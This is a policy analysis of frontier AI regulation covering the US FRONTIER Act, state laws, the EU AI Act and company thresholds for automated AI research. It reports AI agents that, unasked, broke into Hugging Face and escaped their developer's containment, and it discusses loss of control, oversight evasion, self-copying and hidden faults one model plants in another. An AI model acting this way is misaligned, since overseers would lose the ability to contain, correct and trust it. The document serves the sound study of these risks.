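The Under Secretary could use regulations to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no power to lower them. It also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. If those improvements made a lower threshold necessary, the Under Secretary would have no power to meet that requirement.

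Suppose a dangerous hacking ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, and more efficient methods halve that figure every year. In two years, it would take 10^26 operations. In three, it would take half that, and a model with the same ability would no longer count as a frontier model. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, could produce the same result sooner, because the small model's total wouldn't include the computing power used to train the large one.

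One reason to let thresholds rise is that training runs get bigger and prices go up, so fixed figures would gradually cover companies whose models are no longer unusual. Congress could lower the thresholds itself, but a regulator could act faster, and Congress hadn't passed any frontier AI law by December 2026.

The alternative is to focus less on the model and more on the developer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They suggest that the law could apply to companies that spend, for example, at least $1 billion a year on AI research. Training compute is an unreliable sign of danger, and much of the risk depends on what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects its research and uses unreleased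 systems.

That argument fits the 2026 cases well. A duty on the company would have covered both models that OpenAI failed to contain in July, without anyone having to classify either.

The FRONTIER Act uses spending to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but those duties apply only to their frontier models. If a very large developer trained an efficient model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the developer's framework wouldn't have to cover that model, however capable it was. Congress could fix this by making the framework cover every model that a large developer has reason to think is dangerous.

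Regulating companies by size has its own weakness, because a small company can copy or distil a large one's model. People can also obtain an open-weight model without spending anything on training. A law would probably still need a rule for dangerous models outside the big companies, but it could require much less of ordinary small developers.

### How a verifier could lose its licence

Ball also doubts that officials know enough yet to write good technical standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that would certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

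California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. State-approved private organisations would certify AI models, and certification would give the developer a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, a more modest California bill from the same year, would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not use them to replace public standards.

The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for very large developers and protects the verifier instead. A plaintiff could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty a careless IVO faces is therefore the loss of its licence.

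The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This gives the IVO a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to recommend every fix it can think of, since an unnecessary recommendation would harm it much less than a missed one. An IVO that did careful work but missed a flaw nobody could have foreseen would apparently still lose its licence.

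Waiting for catastrophes would be a poor way to find bad verifiers. If a careless IVO's client had a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The bill lets the Under Secretary get other evidence by ordering a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings.

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies choose their accountants and as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. An IVO could therefore attract business by being lenient. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires an annual report by Congress's auditors on the market for IVOs. But if only two or three organisations had the skill to do the work, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close one of them, because a very large developer would have trouble finding a replacement.

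### Emergency orders

The bill's emergency powers come closest to a licence, because the government could use them to stop a model. After giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

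Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would be a clear improvement on the letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. The Secretary would have to identify the danger, state what would end the order, and inform Congress within three days. But courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and under this bill a suspension of that length could end without a court deciding whether the Secretary had the facts right.

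These orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, for example by issuing an export-control letter that cites the danger of rivals copying the technology. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

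The threshold is high. Based on the facts known in July, the Secretary would have struggled to show that OpenAI's agents were about to kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The government could have demanded a report and a new assessment, but it probably couldn't have ordered the pause in training that OpenAI chose.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws while Congress has debated. According to *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's overview of the new requirements, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The Illinois auditors will check whether developers comply with their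 own safeguards, as the FRONTIER Act's annual auditors would. None of the three states has an equivalent of the IVO, which would continually judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York and the federal bill both allow 72 hours. California's law is more explicit than the bill about what a framework must say on internal use. A large developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight, and must send the state regular summaries. These requirements cover automated research about as far as the federal bill does, but no IVO checks the developer's work.

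Rebecca Kern, a reporter interviewed by Broadband Breakfast, said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and she expects the industry to put up less resistance to a federal law modelled on them. If Congress copies these laws, it will be adopting rules that the regulated companies helped shape.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It isn't clear whether "new" refers to laws passed later or to any duty beyond the federal ones. Saxena reports that Trahan's office has described the three states' frontier laws as being "federalized", which suggests the office expects the federal rules to replace them. States could still protect children and enforce general laws on privacy, crime and consumer protection, and their attorneys general could opt in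 to enforce parts of the federal Act.

The clause may leave states more room than either side has noticed. A state couldn't require a safety certificate before training, because the bill treats that as a form of verification. But a state law that barred a company from using a new model for AI research for three months seems to fall outside the clause, because it wouldn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

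State whistleblower protections probably survive too, for the same reason. The federal bill has none, though DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists them among the June draft's provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to their absence in July. The omission is serious for rules on internal use, because employees may be the only people who know that a company is breaking them.

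### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and OpenAI did the same in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI has since endorsed compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, Baker Botts reports. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft protects whistleblowers.

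It gives the government a narrower power to stop a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. No other agency could suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension. But a court hearing takes time, and a model could be attacking hospitals in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act suits a fast attack better because it lets the Secretary act first, though it should provide for earlier court review.

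Automated AI research isn't among the dangers that would let Commerce go to court. Amodei addressed it separately in November by proposing a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

Other proposals would license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years, Broadband Breakfast reports. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, so their survival would depend on a political vote. Government facilities would test high-risk systems in isolation before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. A charter would give the government much more power over developers than registration under the FRONTIER Act. That Act requires large developers to file their ownership and contact details and pay a fee, but it gives officials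 no stated grounds for refusing registration.

### A bill under revision

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package that might include the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

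On 19 November Trahan released a summary of changes to the bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't published the full text by 29 November. Her changes would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would address Fathom's main complaint.

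Politico reported that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for RSI (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would supply information that the July bill doesn't require, but only if it defined RSI well enough for an auditor to check compliance.

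The bill could lose some support if it lets stronger state laws stand. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for one standard across all 50 states, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad federal preemption. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia also attacked a three-year ban on state rules. The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The ban in the July bill has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress changed it.

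Under a rule that lets "more protective" state laws survive, someone also has to decide which laws qualify, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A state might require faster incident reports but define incidents more narrowly, and a court would have to decide which version protected people better.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill Trump opposed would still need substantial Republican support.

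## The EU AI Act: cyber offence and loss of control as systemic risks

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of models that carry "systemic risk". Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them until a year later. It therefore couldn't yet fine anyone for neglecting them when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

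### How a model comes under the rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as risk that comes from capabilities found only in the most advanced models and that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the Act starts with training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure.

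A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The duty to notify can therefore arise during training. The developer can contest the presumption, but must base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

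The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This could cover an efficient but dangerous model that the threshold would miss. The Commission can amend the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

The threshold may cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the Act's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or excuses the weaker models quickly, its AI Office will have to divide its staff among all of them.

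### What the developer must do

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use" (quoted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*).

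The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as a guide to showing compliance, but adds that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

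Signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means *enabling* large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Hugging Face intrusion fits loss of control better, since nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. A developer that tested only whether its model could help criminals would miss this kind of attack.

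The Code is more explicit about self-improvement than the FRONTIER Act. It names self-improvement, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models", as possible origins of a loss of control, and lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a potential source of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, on which the Code draws, mentions the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. A recital can guide a court's interpretation but creates no duty itself, and none of these passages forbids automated research. The developer has to consider whether such research could cause a loss of control, and may continue if it judges the risk acceptable.

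To make that judgement, the developer defines risk tiers in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer describes the precautions each tier would require and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model or its safeguards may fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must fix the problem before it continues developing, selling or using the model.

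For a risk outside the four, a signatory can use other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. This exception doesn't cover loss of control, even though there is no established way to test self-improvement against a threshold. A developer may therefore choose a tier because it is easy to measure, even if it has little to do with loss of control.

### Tests, security and incident reports

The Code's testing rules deal with several of the problems in AISI's work on Mythos Preview. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios could. This ties the token budget to a particular attacker, though it doesn't fix the amount. Testers should also have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

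Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or answer to its management. But the developer chooses them, and no public authority licenses them, whereas one would license an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

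The security rules are mainly meant to keep the model's parameters from getting out. At a minimum, the developer must defend against a group of about ten experienced hackers with up to €1 million and several months to spend. The developer must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. The Code recommends sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. OpenAI's agents didn't need to copy themselves to attack Hugging Face, so in a similar case the Commission would probably have to rely on the broader duty to reduce loss-of-control risk.

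The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. Once a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

In the Medicare case, which OpenAI discovered in August, a five-day limit would have required a report by 5 September at the latest. The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but the Code has no matching deadline for telling the victim.

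The Code handles early warnings better. It can require a developer to reassess its precautions and update its report to the AI Office after a near miss. OpenAI's alert of 27 June might have qualified as one.

### When the duties begin

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* shows. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Yet Article 55 refers to risks from development. According to the Commission's guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run.

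These provisions are compatible if a planned release brings the earlier stages under the rules. A signatory that expects to sell its model in the EU must have a risk framework ready at least two weeks before the launch, and the framework must also cover development. But the Code can't extend the Act to models the Act excludes, because the Code defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the Act.

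Suppose a company outside the EU trains model A and never sells it. The company's researchers use A to help build model B, which goes on sale in Europe.

| What the company does | Does the Act probably cover A? |
|---|---|
| Trains A further and sells the result in the EU as B | Yes, because A and B count as one model |
| Uses A to write code and training data for B, then trains B from scratch and sells it in the EU | No, but the company may have to describe A's part in developing B |
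| Does the same, and also relies on A to screen requests from B's European customers | Yes, because this use can count as placing A on the market |
| Keeps B inside the company too, or sells it only outside the EU | No |

The second row is the hardest case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, including use in processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". If A did most of the research behind B, a regulator could argue that A was essential to providing B.

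That stretches the wording. Once B is finished, the company could delete A and go on serving its customers, which wouldn't be true if A screened their requests. The research exception also counts against it. A regulator might reply that the word "before" limits the exception to models on their way to market, and that A was never one of them. But the regulator would still have to show that the company had placed A on the market, and the company hasn't sold A to anyone.

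So selling B probably doesn't give the company the full set of duties for A. But the AI Office can find out about A through the company's report on B, which must explain how the company developed B and, in broad terms, how it plans to use other AI models to develop B further over the next six months. The company would have to deal with the risk that A had planted a hidden fault in B, because that risk comes from B's own development. The risk of A breaking out of the company's network while doing research would count as a risk from A, not B.

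The report on B is normally due by the time B goes on sale, after the company has already used A to build it. If the company used A to build B and B to build C, but sold only C, the AI Office might first learn of all three generations of models from a single report.

Later generations are easier to regulate once a model is on the market, because the Code covers the developer's own use of such a model. The report must describe how the developer uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

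In the Hugging Face attack, the Act would cover GPT-5.6's role if the model was already on sale in Europe, but probably not the role of the unreleased research model.

A company can also hold a model back from Europe. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. That would have put the model on the EU market only if someone there received it commercially. Mythos 5 is a simpler case because Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable 5. The Code generally treats versions with different safeguards as one model when assessing systemic risk, so selling Fable 5 in the EU would bring Mythos 5 under the rules too.

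### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission says its powers began on 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and information, and back those demands with fines. The AI Office can evaluate a model, with help from outside experts, if the developer's answers aren't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

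Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, and also for giving misleading information or refusing access to the model. Without a fine for refusing access, a developer might do better to refuse than to let the AI Office see a bad result.

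Despite these powers, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before selling a model. A developer acting in good faith can also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. Customers may therefore be using a model while the AI Office is still reading about it. The AI Office can act after the launch, but that may be too late for an open-weight model.

IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in the spring, during the dispute over Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access to the model if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. By September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA's work can help Europe prepare its defences. But the agency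 doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so its tests don't replace an evaluation by the AI Office, which could lead to a fine or a recall.

### Parliament's debates on cyber-capable models

Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that, at a committee debate on 6 May, members of the European Parliament said EU rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos. The director of the Commission's AI Office described the powers it would gain in August, including the power to access models, impose fines and restrict sales.

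A full debate, requested by the liberal Renew group, followed on 19 May under the title "EU cybersecurity and preparedness in view of advanced AI systems". The group's statement, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), describes Europe as a "digital colony" and calls for less dependence on foreign AI, cloud services and chips. Four groups from the centre-right to the left wanted a dedicated European strategy, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

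Much of this concerned how Europe could get access to the models rather than how to test them, and the two goals can conflict. A developer that finds the AI Act burdensome can keep a model out of Europe, which puts the model beyond the AI Office's reach and also prevents European defenders from using it. Tougher rules on models sold in Europe would give developers more reason to do this.

The Commission tried to address both problems in July. Its plan (European Commission, *New EU plan to address risks and opportunities of advanced AI*, 2026) would build up European capacity to evaluate models and set clearer conditions for access to them. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. When Parliament debated the plan on 7 July, the Finnish member Aura Salla argued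 that Europe had strong AI research but lacked infrastructure and had too few companies at the frontier (Euronews, 2026). Better tests would give the AI Office evidence that didn't come from the developer, but they wouldn't fill those gaps.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under the Code, developers largely set their own limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they decide how much risk is acceptable but must set their risk tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as a useful commitment. Before a company has a finished model that it badly wants to sell, it has to decide what would make it stop.

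The commitment isn't very firm, because the company can revise its framework. It could raise a tier as a model approached it. The company would have to record the reason and send the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days, so it couldn't hide the change from the Office. But to stop this, the Commission would have to object and be able to show that the new tier was inadequate. The public might see only a summary.

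Limits written into the Act could quickly become outdated, which is a good reason to leave them out. Someone choosing a fixed cyber test in early 2025 might well have picked AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, and a year later Mythos Preview could complete most of them. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so signatories have to move to harder tests without waiting for an amendment. The drafters suggested a review about every two years, which would be far too slow for a list of named tests.

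The flexibility works better for cyber offence than for loss of control. If one developer's cyber tier looks lax, the AI Office can compare it with other companies' frameworks and with results from AISI's cyber ranges. It could also publish a minimum tier for cyber offence as guidance and revise it as models improve. The Office would have much less evidence to challenge a developer's choice of tier for automated research.

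Either way, the AI Office needs staff who can tell a strict tier from a lax one. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and suggested copying AISI, which recruits directly from the leading developers and pays technical staff far more than governments usually do.

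## Company thresholds for automated AI research, and attempts to measure it

A regulator looking for a threshold on automated AI research could start with those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written for themselves and published. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold.

### Three company thresholds

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets out which dangerous capabilities it watches for and how it plans to respond to them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's current threshold for automated research. Anthropic meets it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.

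Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For a doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The table uses OpenAI's threshold from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

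| Developer | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for full automation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years' progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part | A model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work, with progress described in risk reports |
| OpenAI | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stronger security at the lower level, and at the upper level a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
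| Google DeepMind | AI use has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Tighter security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

Only OpenAI's framework provides for a halt, and one of its two tests for halting is slow to apply because it requires a lasting speedup in research. If research ran at five times its 2024 speed for three months before OpenAI was satisfied that the speedup had lasted, the company would already have made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

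The wording has become less exact over time. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, gave a threefold speedup in algorithmic progress as an example, but the 2025 version gives no number. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had two thresholds. The lower was a model that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper was a roughly thousandfold increase within a year in effective training compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic had to have specified security in place once a model crossed either threshold.

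Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and changed the research threshold again before its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February version as a plan the company can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

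### Why lines of code say little about research speed

The best-known figure on automated research is Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, which was over 80% in May. It can't show whether a company has met any of these thresholds, because coding is only part of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 73 hours, so research is about 1.37 times faster. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other work would still take 70 hours, and research would be only 1.43 times faster.

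The example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may run more experiments or build more tools once coding takes less time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If their mix of work had stayed the same, their code output could have risen only as fast as their research.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used a standard economic model to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code would raise research productivity. In the model's simplest form, research output per person rises by a factor of *M*^*β*, where *M* is the multiple by which code output increases and *β* is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8, each researcher would become about 2.8 times as productive if coding had taken half their time, and about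 1.9 times if it had taken 30%.

These figures treat a line of AI-written code as equal in value to a line from 2024. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the uncertainty was large. When Kwa corrects for these extra lines and assumes AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also write code they don't need because it has become easy or fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but says others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

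### Separating AI from staff and compute

More productive researchers don't speed up the whole company by the same factor, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Doubling a company's research staff speeds up its research by about 46%, and doubling its computing power speeds it up by about 37%. Doing both makes research twice as fast, with no help from AI. A law that set a threshold at "twice as fast", regardless of the cause, could therefore catch a company that had only hired people and bought chips.

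AI can also have a large effect before it doubles a company's pace. Under the same formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the company by only about 1.8 times, and doubling its pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because tripling computing power in a year would add a further factor of about 1.6. That factor doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold, but people trying to keep up with the models have to cope with the combined speedup.

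Developers were already adding staff and chips in earlier years, so the baseline includes steady growth in both. To attribute a speedup to AI, an investigator has to show that staff, chips, data and scientific luck didn't improve faster than before. Almost all the records needed to show this belong to the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got access to many of those records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

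The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three models that Anthropic hadn't released. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. An outsider who tested only released models would therefore have had much weaker evidence of acceleration.

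METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If that means 80% of the extra progress, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

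Under Anthropic's current wording, that would probably count as a substantial part of a doubling. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it asked whether there had been a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI, and concluded that it was well short of one. METR's best guess in October would still fall slightly short of that standard, even though the company was improving its models twice as fast. A small change in a threshold's wording can therefore decide whether a company has crossed it.

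Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may instead explain some of the acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But they first appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up again after October 2025.

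METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR study, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

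Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would give other developers a guide to going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't rule out giving the evidence to a regulator who must keep it secret.

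### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's assessments changed quickly in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and METR thought the results provided little information about the overall risk.

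In the August report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The confidence interval on the later data ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so calculating the factor to more decimal places could not have settled the question.

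On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything observed in current ones. The day before that filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the one about Mythos 5.2 covers a single model rather than the direction of the company's research.

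A threshold that counts expected as well as measured acceleration can take effect earlier. Benchmark scores for a finished model reflect how fast research was going months before, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected research to go, or when. A law that used such a threshold could require developers to file dated forecasts with the regulator, who could compare them with later results.

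Crossing the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for "eyes on everything", which means recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous aims.

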